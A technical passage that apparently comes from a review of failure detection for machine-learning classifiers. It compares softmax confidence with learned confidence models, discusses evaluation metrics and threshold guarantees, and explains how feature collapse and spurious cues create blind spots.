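- TrustScore, which divides the distance to the nearest training example of another class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class.

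Bernhardt and colleagues trained all the classifiers with dropout, because dropout can change how well MSP ranks predictions. Some earlier studies had compared dropout-based scores with MSP from a network trained without dropout.

No score consistently beat MSP. MSP's AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but on most of them, a threshold that flagged 20% of the correct predictions still missed many errors. Ensembles raised accuracy, for example from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, without consistently improving the ranking of predictions by confidence. TrustScore did much worse than MSP on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the features of different classes overlapped more. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the tests with two other architectures, leaving out the three methods that needed separate training, and again found no score that beat MSP.

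The result for ConfidNet is weaker evidence than the others. Bernhardt and colleagues write that they did not tune the main model further while training ConfidNet, so they apparently skipped the fine-tuning stage that produced much of ConfidNet's gain on CIFAR-100. The ultrasound results are also imprecise, because the test set had only about 156 images and the classifier misclassified about 40.

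### How a different classifier changes the result

In the CIFAR-100 row of the ConfidNet table, ConfidNet has the better AUROC but the worse AURC. Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to choose, separately for each score, whether to train the classifier with dropout. As a result, the MSP figures come from a classifier with 75.1% accuracy and the ConfidNet figures from one with 73.3%. Their rounding experiment also includes MSP results for a classifier with 73.3% accuracy, apparently the same one used for ConfidNet. The table adds these results, along with AUGRC (lower is better). AURC and AUGRC are multiplied by 1,000, and the AUGRC in the second row is calculated from accuracy and AUROC.

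| Score | Classifier's accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.1% | 87.4% | 70.2 | 54.6 |
| MSP | 73.3% | 87.3% | 77.4 | 60.5 |
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 | 57.5 |

ConfidNet beats MSP on all three measures when both use the same classifier, so a team whose classifier is frozen would do better with ConfidNet. If the team can still choose its classifier, the more accurate classifier with MSP is the better option.

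Changing the classifier can also make a new confidence score look better than it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 inputs, and MSP has an AUROC of 80%. A new training method makes ten more predictions wrong but gives them the lowest confidence. If the AUROC among the other 90 predictions stays at 80%, the overall AUROC rises to 90% even though accuracy drops to 80%. AUGRC, for which lower is better, correctly worsens from 0.023 to 0.036.

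Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, measure how well an image matches descriptions of visual attributes, such as the humps on a camel's back. Their confidence score depends on how many of the best matches belong to the predicted class. They report that this method reduced the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet.

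That figure matches a comparison with MSP on CLIP classifiers that were 58% to 59% accurate, whereas the new method was 63.0% accurate. On another attribute-based classifier with 63.2% accuracy, MSP had a rate of 71.3% and the new method had 69.2%, which leaves a gain of about two points. Both had an AUROC of 80.8%.

### How AUPR-Error changes with accuracy

AUPR-Error can improve when the classifier gets worse, even if AUROC does not change. Suppose flagging a share f of the correct predictions also flags a share 1 − (1 − f)⁹ of the errors. AUROC is then 90%, whatever the classifier's accuracy. At f = 10%, 61% of the errors are flagged. With 10,000 predictions and 95% accuracy, 306 of the 1,256 flagged predictions are errors, so precision is 24%. With 70% accuracy, 1,838 of the 2,538 flagged predictions are errors, so precision is 72%.

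Averaging the precision over all thresholds gives AUPR-Error:

| Classifier's accuracy | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 6% | 1 |
| 95% | 90% | 25% | 6 |
| 90% | 90% | 41% | 14 |
| 70% | 90% | 72% | 66 |

Jaeger and colleagues point out that AUPR-Error is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most errors. The measure is still valid for comparing scores on one frozen classifier, but not for comparing gains across datasets.

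### AUROC, AURC and AUGRC

The two 2022 benchmarks take opposite approaches to comparing confidence scores when the classifiers also differ. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC because a more accurate classifier can lower the risk-coverage curve even if its confidence score is no better. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because users care how many errors get through, and a system can reduce that number either by making fewer errors or by detecting more of them. AUROC is suitable for comparing scores on one frozen classifier, while a measure that includes accuracy is better for comparing complete systems.

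One confident error made up most of the AURC in the ten-prediction example, and such errors also weigh heavily in large test sets. An error at rank t among N predictions, counting from the most confident, adds

(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

With 9,000 test images, an error on the image ranked most confident adds 0.0011 to the AURC. That is a fifth of ConfidNet's total AURC on CIFAR-10 and 14 times what an error in the middle of the ranking adds. The same top-ranked error adds only twice as much to the AUGRC as one in the middle.

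*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* reports a CIFAR-10 comparison in which Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC than entropy with dropout averaging, but a worse AURC. The worse AURC came from a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or incorrectly labeled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six datasets, but no method consistently beat MSP.

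The result of the comparison can depend on the choice of measure, even for a frozen classifier. Shin and Kim tested TrustScore in 385 combinations of classifier and altered test set. It did at least as well as MSP in 130 of them by excess AURC but in only 17 by AUROC. A builder should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work, including *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), confirms that softmax-based scores are hard to beat at detecting mistakes, and also shows that a carefully limited combination can improve on MSP slightly. Shin and Kim compared MSP with 18 other published scores on altered ImageNet photographs, using larger and more modern classifiers than those of 2022. They give full results for three classifiers. Only one of the 18 scores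 had a higher mean AUROC than MSP on any of the three, by 0.02 percentage points.

Their own score, which combines MSP with a class-specific distance in feature space, matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations by excess AURC. The gains were small. Mean AUROC rose by 0.1 points on a vision transformer, 0.5 on ConvNeXt-B and 0.9 on EfficientNet-B4. The combined score has one tuned weight and equals MSP when that weight is 1, which limits how much worse than MSP it can perform.

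The 385 combinations are not independent tests. All but ten use corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation images, and Shin and Kim tuned the weight on the clean versions of those images. Tuning a single weight leaves little room for overfitting, but the test data were not fully untouched.

The combination helps less when MSP is already good. Shin and Kim tested two versions of one vision transformer that differed only in fine-tuning. The combined score gained 0.08 points on altered images for the version whose MSP had an AUROC of 87.8% on ordinary images, and 0.42 points for the version whose MSP had 86.5%. A builder can therefore measure MSP first and expect little from a combination if MSP already ranks predictions well.

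Gogulapati found that adding a feature distance to MSP and entropy made error detection worse on CIFAR-10. This was a single run on one network, but Shin and Kim's results suggest a reason. On two convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, their feature distance alone had an AUROC of only 55% to 57%, compared with about 75% on vision transformers. Gogulapati also found that MSP and entropy ranked the test images almost identically, so using both added nothing.

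*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests a different kind of score, based on how much the prediction changes when an image is slightly altered in each of six ways, such as rotating or blurring it. In 201 evaluations with three seeds per configuration, this score was on average worse than MSP at detecting errors on clean images in every family of classifier. For frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

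The score helped on images with added noise, where confidence was misleading. But a combination fitted on noisy images lost its advantage on images altered in other ways. Anyone who tunes on one kind of alteration should therefore test on another.

### Setting a threshold for a target error rate

Once the confidence model has passed these tests, the builder needs to choose a threshold. The scores do not have to be calibrated, because the builder can count how many errors pass each threshold on held-out examples. But an observed error rate of 5% does not guarantee a true rate of at most 5%, since the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance.

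Suppose that n held-out predictions pass a threshold that the builder fixed in advance, and k of them are wrong. Let r be the target error rate and δ the acceptable chance of a false guarantee. The threshold is acceptable if

Σ C(n, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing from i = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is r. For a target of 5% and δ = 5%, it allows the following numbers of errors:

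| Accepted held-out predictions | Most errors allowed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% |

If the builder tries ten thresholds and keeps the best, any of the ten could pass by luck. Dividing δ by ten corrects for this and lowers the number of errors allowed in 1,000 predictions from 38 to 32.

Jaeger and colleagues tested a related algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv, which searches for the threshold with the highest coverage that still meets the guarantee. They applied it to ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a target error rate of 15%. The guarantee held on ordinary test images but failed as they corrupted the images more strongly. With stricter values of δ, it failed only at higher levels of corruption.

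The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples have correct labels, are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as future inputs. Ten scans of one patient do not count as ten independent examples. The classifier and confidence model must also stay unchanged. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over accepted predictions, so the rate for one class or group of patients can be much higher.

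A drop in the classifier's accuracy is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, the tissue classifier's accuracy was 94.0% on ordinary test slides and 73.9% on slides from a new hospital. With those accuracies, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong would rise from 2.1% to 10.5%, even if the confidence model worked as well as before. In the same tests, MSP's AUROC also fell, from 89.2% to 71.2%. Before using the threshold at a new hospital, the builder should label a sample of accepted predictions from that hospital and repeat the calculation.

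## How a confidence model inherits the classifier's blind spots

A confidence model that reads only the classifier's features z computes its score as c = G(z), so it must give two inputs with identical features the same score. Making the model larger or training it on more data doesn't change this. Adding the logits and predicted class doesn't either, because the classifier computes both from z. A Dirichlet model that reads only z likewise outputs the same distribution for both inputs.

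### A thousand inputs with the same features

Suppose that 1,000 inputs share the same z, and that 900 of them are ordinary and 100 are unusual. The classifier is right on 95% of the ordinary inputs and 10% of the unusual ones, which makes 855 + 10 = 865 correct predictions. The confidence model has to give all 1,000 inputs the same score, and the score with the lowest squared error or cross-entropy is 0.865. This is a little low for the ordinary inputs and far too high for the unusual ones.

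The score would pass a calibration check, because 86.5% of the predictions scored 0.865 are right. If unusual inputs grow to half of the traffic, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525, but the score stays at 0.865 because z is unchanged. Refitting the confidence model on the new traffic would lower the score to 0.525 for every input. This would restore calibration, but the score still couldn't be used to reject the unusual inputs and keep the others. On the original 1,000 inputs, a score that separated the two groups would have an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.50 for a constant score.

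Two inputs rarely have exactly equal features in a real network, but nearly equal features have almost the same effect on a small confidence model. If a logistic regression has weights w, its scores for two inputs with features z₁ and z₂ differ by at most ‖w‖ · ‖z₁ − z₂‖ / 4. With a weight norm of 2 and features 0.1 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.05. A larger model can draw a sharper boundary between the two inputs, but it needs examples from both sides to learn where the boundary belongs.

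Shin and Kim similarly acknowledge that their combination of MSP and feature distance can't detect a confident error whose features are typical of the wrong class. The combination did improve on MSP for the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, so the features evidently help detect many of the errors there.

### Why classification training removes differences

Feature collapse occurs when a classifier maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones. This happens in the layers before the features z, so a confidence model that reads all of z still cannot tell those inputs apart. It can recover differences that are present in z but ignored by the final layer.

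Cross-entropy does not discourage collapse, because the loss depends only on the probabilities for the known classes, and keeping a difference that does not help predict the class does not lower it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks. If the features that distinguish the two match part of a dog, the classifier may confidently label the dog a truck. Discarding information can even help during training. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that relying on spurious correlations may improve performance on the training distribution, and that the resulting features may not change when the inputs do.

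Long training can add to the problem. A network's loss can keep falling after it makes almost no training errors, and the features of each class then tend to contract towards a single point. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects this effect, known as neural collapse, to feature collapse. The two differ because neural collapse describes familiar inputs of one class, and the features of an unfamiliar input could still lie elsewhere.

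Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained two small networks, each with two hidden layers of 17 neurons. One also had a layer that compares the features with learned reference points. Both reached about 99% test accuracy, but a two-dimensional plot of the features showed the classes overlapping in the plain network and well separated in the other. Test accuracy therefore did not reveal this difference. The plot probably exaggerates the overlap, because a network with 99% accuracy must still separate the classes in its 17 features. The plot also includes only points from the two familiar classes, so it doesn't show how either network represents unfamiliar points.

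A second two-moons experiment, in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), does include points far from both crescents. It uses a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. The Gaussian process should become less confident as features move away from those of the training points, yet it remained certain far outside the crescents. The network must have given those distant points features close to those of the training points. An ordinary softmax classifier was also certain everywhere except near the boundary, but that is weaker evidence of this feature collapse, because logits can keep growing with distance even without it.

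The same paper reports that, on real images, one Gaussian process method classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy but had an AUROC of 0.498 for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, no better than guessing. With a network constrained to preserve distances, accuracy was 95.7% and the AUROC was 0.959. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prove that their training objective pushes features together, but the proof concerns the Gaussian process and does not carry over to plain cross-entropy.

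A builder who has some unfamiliar inputs can partly check whether the classifier gives them the same features as familiar ones. Inputs with the same features must have the same density under any estimate made from those features, so *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares histograms of the density for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the histograms do not overlap, none of the tested unfamiliar inputs has the same features as a tested familiar one. Overlap does not prove that any of them do, because different feature vectors can have the same density.

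### Classifiers trained on a single domain

Collapse may be especially severe when all the training images are of one kind. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) divides an input x into class features x_y, which determine its label, and domain features x_d, which determine what kind of image it is. In a collection of X-rays, the features that mark an image as an X-ray don't help distinguish one disease from another.

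Their theorem concerns a network that minimises the information bottleneck loss

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where I is mutual information and β sets the balance between compressing the input and predicting the label y. The argument has four steps.

1. Consider only features z that keep everything x reveals about the label. I(z; y) is the same for all of them, so only I(x; z) can differ.
2. The network computes z from x without randomness, so I(x; z) equals the entropy of z.
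3. The domain features are independent of the class features. Storing anything about them adds entropy and does not help predict the label.
4. At the lowest loss, therefore, I(x_d; z) = 0, and z contains no information about the domain features.

These conditions are idealised. Ordinary cross-entropy training has no explicit compression term, and Yang and colleagues accept that a large network with little regularisation may not compress its inputs this far. The theorem also describes only training inputs, which all come from one domain. It implies that an image from another domain will get familiar features only if the network still ignores domain features on such images.

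For partial compression, they use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a prediction can be when the available information is small. With two equally common domains it becomes

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

where e is the error rate of a detector that reads z, and I is the number of bits that z carries about the domain. If z carries 0.1 bits, every such detector is wrong at least 32% of the time.

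The experiments used 11 single-domain datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, plant leaves, rocks, butterflies, food, clothing, household waste, playing cards and yoga poses. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on two thirds of the classes in each dataset and used images from the remaining classes as unfamiliar images from the same domain. They repeated this with five random selections of classes. Unfamiliar images from other domains came from eight collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays.

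They then added a filter based on DINOv2, a separate network pretrained on a wide variety of images without class labels. The filter uses DINOv2's features to measure how far an image lies from its 50 nearest neighbours among the training images. It rejects images beyond a threshold distance, set to accept 99% of the training images, and passes the rest to an ordinary OOD detector, which reads the classifier's own features.

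The table gives false positive rates for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, meaning the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. ReAct limits unusually large activations before computing the logits. The averages exclude the rock dataset.

| Detector | Colon, same domain | Colon, other domains | Average, same domain | Average, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
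| MSP | 59.1 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| ReAct | 39.0 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.0 | 13.2 | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Filter, then ReAct | 40.6 | 0.7 | 72.3 | 4.1 |
| Filter, then nearest neighbours | 41.5 | 0.2 | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2 neighbours alone | 67.4 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 0.9 |

On colon tissue, the filter cut ReAct's false positive rate for other domains from 61.2% to 0.7%. Most of that drop reflects ReAct's failure to use information about the domain that was in the classifier's features. The nearest-neighbour detector used the same features and had a false positive rate of only 13.2%, so they still held a good deal of that information.

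A comparison within DINOv2 is better evidence that training on classes removes domain information. With DINOv2's original features, the nearest-neighbour detector let through an average of 0.9% of images from other domains. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on each dataset's classes, the same kind of detector let through 25.4%. For images of unfamiliar classes from the same domain, the rate fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

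The filter barely helped reject images from those unfamiliar classes, because a new type of colon tissue still looks like colon tissue. With or without it, more than half of such images passed on average. The filter also worked poorly for rocks, where 52.5% of images from other domains passed even when it was combined with the nearest-neighbour detector. The rock photographs included outliers such as a marble countertop, which made the threshold for accepting 99% of the training images much looser. Accepting 98% instead reduced the share of images from other domains that passed to 27.9%.

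Yang and colleagues state that they did not measure I(x_d; z) directly. A detector that works well proves that the features contain domain information, but one that works badly doesn't prove that they lack it, because the detector may be using the features poorly. All of these detectors are built to flag unfamiliar inputs, and none was trained on the classifier's right and wrong answers, so it is an inference that a learned confidence model would have the same weakness. The inference is strong for inputs whose features coincide with those of familiar inputs, and weaker where the features still differ.

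### Missing classes and wrong labels

A confidence model can also inherit a blind spot from the classifier's training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' in a two-dimensional plot. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A confidence model fitted on the same three classes would learn that cat-like features usually come with a correct prediction, and would probably assign high confidence to the label "cat" on a dog.

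Wrong labels cause a different problem, because they change which predictions count as errors. Suppose annotators label every photograph of one poisonous mushroom species as edible, in both the classifier's training set and the confidence model's. The classifier learns to predict "edible" for that species, and because this matches the recorded labels, the confidence model learns to score those predictions close to 1. Even if the features identify the species perfectly, the confidence model has no training examples in which "edible" is the wrong prediction for it.

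Random labelling mistakes can be less harmful than systematic ones. Chen and colleagues' white-box confidence model still ranked predictions well when 30% of the labels were wrong. That result doesn't show that the model would cope with a systematic mistake like the one with the mushrooms, which the test labels might also contain.

### Cues that work only in the training data

A classifier may rely on something that merely tends to accompany a class, such as water behind a seabird. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the type of bird in the training images, then tested the classifier on landscapes that belonged to neither class. It labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the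 land scenes as landbirds.

As the match between bird and background rose from 50% to 90%, the share of landscapes that Energy failed to reject rose from 59.9% to 74.4%. The size of this increase is uncertain because the results varied by about 12 points between runs, and there were only four. The increase was larger for one collection of unrelated scenes, from 19.7% to 57.4%.

Reading the features helped much more with unrelated images than with landscapes. The table shows false positive rates in percent when the background matched the bird 70% of the time. The Gram score compares correlations between features with those seen in training.

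| Score | Landscapes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7 | 47.5 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4 | 0.8 |
| Gram score | 58.3 | 0.7 |

The features contained enough information to identify almost all the unrelated images. A landscape has the background cue that the classifier relies on, so its features are harder to tell from those of a bird in front of the same background. These scores are also OOD detectors, not confidence models trained on errors.

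Spurious cues can also make a classifier confident in ordinary mistakes. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs partly from the chest tubes used to treat it, and so fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube. Rejecting low-confidence predictions can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for such a group. Suppose that, among 100 of these patients, the classifier is right about 60 with a confidence of 0.7 and wrong about 40 with a confidence of 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only the 40 mistakes, so accuracy for the group falls from 60% to zero.

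A learned confidence model can sometimes detect a cue that the classifier's own confidence hides. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) examines a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as old or young. Women made up 39.5% of the photographs of older people but 55.0% of the classifier's mistakes on them. The paper trains a linear model for each class on validation images to separate correct predictions from mistakes. These models picked up the pattern more strongly than the classifier's confidence did. They read CLIP image embeddings rather than the classifier's own features, so they may have used some information that the classifier had discarded.

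Language models have a similar problem with facts. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, which leads to a true statement about where he studied and a false one about where he was born. They asked two models 12,293 factual questions and grouped the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the question. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and recording how much the output probabilities changed.

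For LLaMA-3, methods that read internal signals distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 when the wrong answers depended weakly on the subject, and between 0.48 and 0.69 when they depended strongly on it. The grouping explains some of the similarity between strongly dependent wrong answers and correct ones, because it includes only wrong answers that changed at least as much as the average correct one. But Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered the hidden states directly, a test they hadn't used to form the groups. Strongly dependent wrong answers made up about 1% of answers on the least popular subjects and 14% on the most popular, where they accounted for nearly a third of all errors.

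### Errors that the features reveal but the confidence model never learned

A confidence model may miss an error because its training set had none like it. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) includes a learned classifier of right and wrong predictions among its baselines. All the methods used validation data from the original distribution and were then tested on changed data. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve in percent, where higher is better.

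| Changed test data | MSP | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Tissue slides from new hospitals | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Waterbirds with balanced backgrounds | 94.4 | 94.0 |

The learned classifier gained at most 2.7 points and lost slightly on Waterbirds. It is unclear from these figures alone whether the features or the training examples lacked the necessary information.

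Li and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping the features fixed. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose which principal components of the features to use in the Mahalanobis distance. AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. The features therefore already contained the information needed for better detection, but nothing in the familiar data indicated which components mattered. The right choice also depended on the unfamiliar images. For one vision transformer, the components that worked best for images of new ImageNet-like classes made detection worse for textures and for plants and animals.

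Missing examples do not always create a blind spot. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that read a language model's hidden states to detect whether an earlier value in a multi-step calculation had been corrupted. Each test left one type of corruption out of the probes' training, such as a number that was off by one or had the wrong unit. The probes still detected the missing type with a score above 0.91, where 1 is perfect, for every combination of model and type. However, all the types were deliberate corruptions of an earlier value, so they may have had more in common than a classifier's natural errors do.

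### What more data can fix

A builder can test whether more examples would help by collecting inputs from a suspected blind spot. Li and colleagues did this by training a linear classifier on the frozen features of familiar and unfamiliar images and measuring its AUROC on held-out images. Even with the largest model they tested, the remaining error was above 5% for images close to ImageNet. A nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, so calling the remaining error irreducible, as they do, is too strong. It is sensible to try both kinds of classifier, and to suspect that the features have lost the needed information only if both fail with plenty of examples.

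| Cause of the blind spot | More examples for the confidence model | More data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Identical features | Correct the average score but cannot separate the inputs | Helps if the labels depend on the lost difference |
| Missing class | Help only if its features already differ | Helps if the new class has its own label |
| Systematic wrong labels | Help only if someone corrects the labels | Helps only if someone corrects the labels |
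| Spurious cue | Help if they include cases where the cue is misleading and the features show it | Helps if it includes such cases |
| Errors missing from the confidence model's training set | Usually help | Not needed |

Cheang and colleagues tested how well a language model could learn from labelled examples to refuse questions it would answer wrongly while still answering the others. When they used wrong answers that depended weakly on the subject, the model learned to refuse 82% of such questions. With strongly dependent wrong answers, it refused only 33%, because their hidden states overlapped heavily with those of correct answers.

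More examples of familiar inputs can make a blind spot worse. Li and colleagues trained a final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from a frozen network's features, and estimated the uncertainty in that layer's weights. With more training images, this uncertainty shrank and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching that of an ordinary final layer.

New examples also need to resemble the errors that will occur in use. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines had a third class for everything else, trained on cups and skyscrapers. It assigned bottles and cans to the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines and keyboards.

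## Giving the confidence model information the classifier discarded

When the classifier gives two inputs the same penultimate features, a confidence model needs another source of information to tell them apart. It can read an earlier layer, a retrained copy of the classifier's encoder, the raw input or a second pretrained network. Developers can also retrain the classifier so that its features keep more information about the input. These sources contain more differences between inputs, but most of those differences are unrelated to whether the classifier is right. A learned confidence model therefore needs more examples to find the useful ones, and a detector that flags anything unusual raises more false alarms.

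### Earlier layers

An earlier layer's features can contain differences that later layers removed. A confidence model can read these features without any change to the classifier and with little extra computation. Jordahn and colleagues found that using an earlier layer often helps in regression. For classifiers, *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* gives a rule for choosing the layer. For each layer, it divides the variance of the features within classes by their total variance. A ratio near 0 is a sign of neural collapse. Among the layers with a ratio above 0.2, the rule selects the one where assigning each image to the nearest class average gives the highest accuracy.

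With a VGG-16 network trained on handwritten digits, using the chosen layer instead of the last one raised the AUROC for detecting clothing images from 0.93 to 1.00. With a ResNet-18, the last layer already scored 0.99 and the change made no difference. The rule uses only familiar images, so it does not guarantee that unfamiliar ones have distinct features in the chosen layer.

Very early layers are unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) estimated the density of the training features at several layers of a ResNet-18 and treated low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The table gives AUROC.

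| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.934 | 0.907 |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.689 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.736 |

An AUROC of 0.042 means layer 1 scored almost every house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.958, but the same reversal would ruin the detector in the first row, and the training images do not show which direction is right.

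Early layers also flagged noisy images sooner than deep layers did. These flags are false alarms if the classifier still labels the images correctly. A confidence model trained to predict whether the classifier is right can learn to ignore harmless changes, but only if its training examples include them.

### A retrained encoder or the raw input

ConfidNet's retrained copy of the encoder can learn to keep a difference between inputs that the original discards, but this doubles the computation. The copy can learn to cover only the blind spots that appear among the training errors, because it learns from those errors. A new network that reads the raw input has the same limit and must learn to process images from scratch, but it doesn't need access to the classifier's weights.

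Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, developed a method of this kind called IO-CUE. A second network g reads the input x and the frozen network's prediction f(x), and outputs a variance. It learns to minimise the average of

(y − f(x))² / 2g + ½ log g

For an input with an average squared error of e², the minimum is at g = e². For example, if the frozen network is typically wrong by 0.5 metres, the best variance is 0.25 square metres.

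Bramlage and Curio tested IO-CUE on a network that estimates depth from indoor photographs. They trained g on about 3,000 of the frozen network's 27,000 training images. IO-CUE's predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the actual error, compared with 0.40 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.35 for BayesCap, an earlier method that reads only the prediction.

IO-CUE was less successful with unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC for detecting mirror images of the indoor photographs was 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble. Adding altered images to its training data helped a lot. In one experiment, mirror images raised the AUROC for detecting street scenes from 0.6 to 0.99. A smaller version of g improved from 0.5 to 0.9, and Bramlage and Curio conclude that g needs to be about as complex as the frozen network. More training data improved calibration but made the ranking of errors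 worse, and they do not explain why.

To check that g used both inputs, they paired clean photographs with predictions made from altered ones. The uncertainty tended to be higher for alterations on which the frozen network made larger errors, so g was using the prediction. The uncertainty also rose when they added noise only to the photograph. The method is so far limited to regression. A depth map has a value for every pixel, while a classifier outputs one number per class, so a classifier's prediction may reveal less about its errors.

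### A second pretrained network

A network trained on other data may represent differences that the classifier never learned. The DINOv2 filter tested on single-domain classifiers used such differences to reject images from other domains. It needed no labelled errors but required running a second large network on every image.

To detect ordinary mistakes, *Great Models Think Alike* (2023) compares an image's nearest neighbours in the classifier's features with its nearest neighbours in CLIP's. In the paper's examples, images with low agreement between the two sets of neighbours tend to be complex or contain several objects.

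Comparing two models' predicted labels can work much worse. *DECIDER* (2024) flags an error when a second model disagrees with the classifier, and measures success with a correlation where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With plain CLIP as the second model, the correlation was −0.01 using class names and 0.02 using descriptions of each class's attributes. It was 0.46 when the second model was a variant of the classifier itself, guided by those descriptions.

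A second network that is weak at the task also causes many false alarms. Lafon and colleagues report that CLIP is right on only 35.8% of the satellite images in EuroSAT. If a specialised classifier were right on 95% of them, it would be right and CLIP wrong on at least 59.2% of the images, so rejecting every disagreement would reject at least 62% of the classifier's correct predictions. A confidence model that reads CLIP's features instead of its labels could learn when to ignore CLIP, but it would need labelled examples to do so.

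### Training the classifier to preserve distances

Retraining the classifier, usually with a bi-Lipschitz constraint, can reduce feature collapse. The constraint requires the distance between any two inputs' features to lie between K₁d and K₂d, where d is the distance between the inputs. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

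Residual connections and spectral normalisation are a common way to approximate this constraint. A residual layer adds its input to the result of its computation, so h(x) = x + r(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If r stretches distances by at most c, then

(1 − c)d ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + c)d

With c = 0.5, two inputs that are 4 apart stay between 2 and 6 apart. The lower limit is useful only if c is below 1.

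van Amersfoort and colleagues combine both techniques with a Gaussian process in a method called Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE). The Gaussian process reads 640 features and compares them with ten learned reference points. One pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the ordinary network.

DUE distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958. The same kind of Gaussian process on a network without the constraints scored 0.876, but that network also had a different architecture. An ordinary softmax classifier with DUE's architecture scored 0.932, which suggests that the gain is smaller. DUE was less accurate than the softmax classifier, at 95.6% compared with 96.2%. An ensemble of five networks beat both, with an AUROC of 0.967 and an accuracy of 96.6%.

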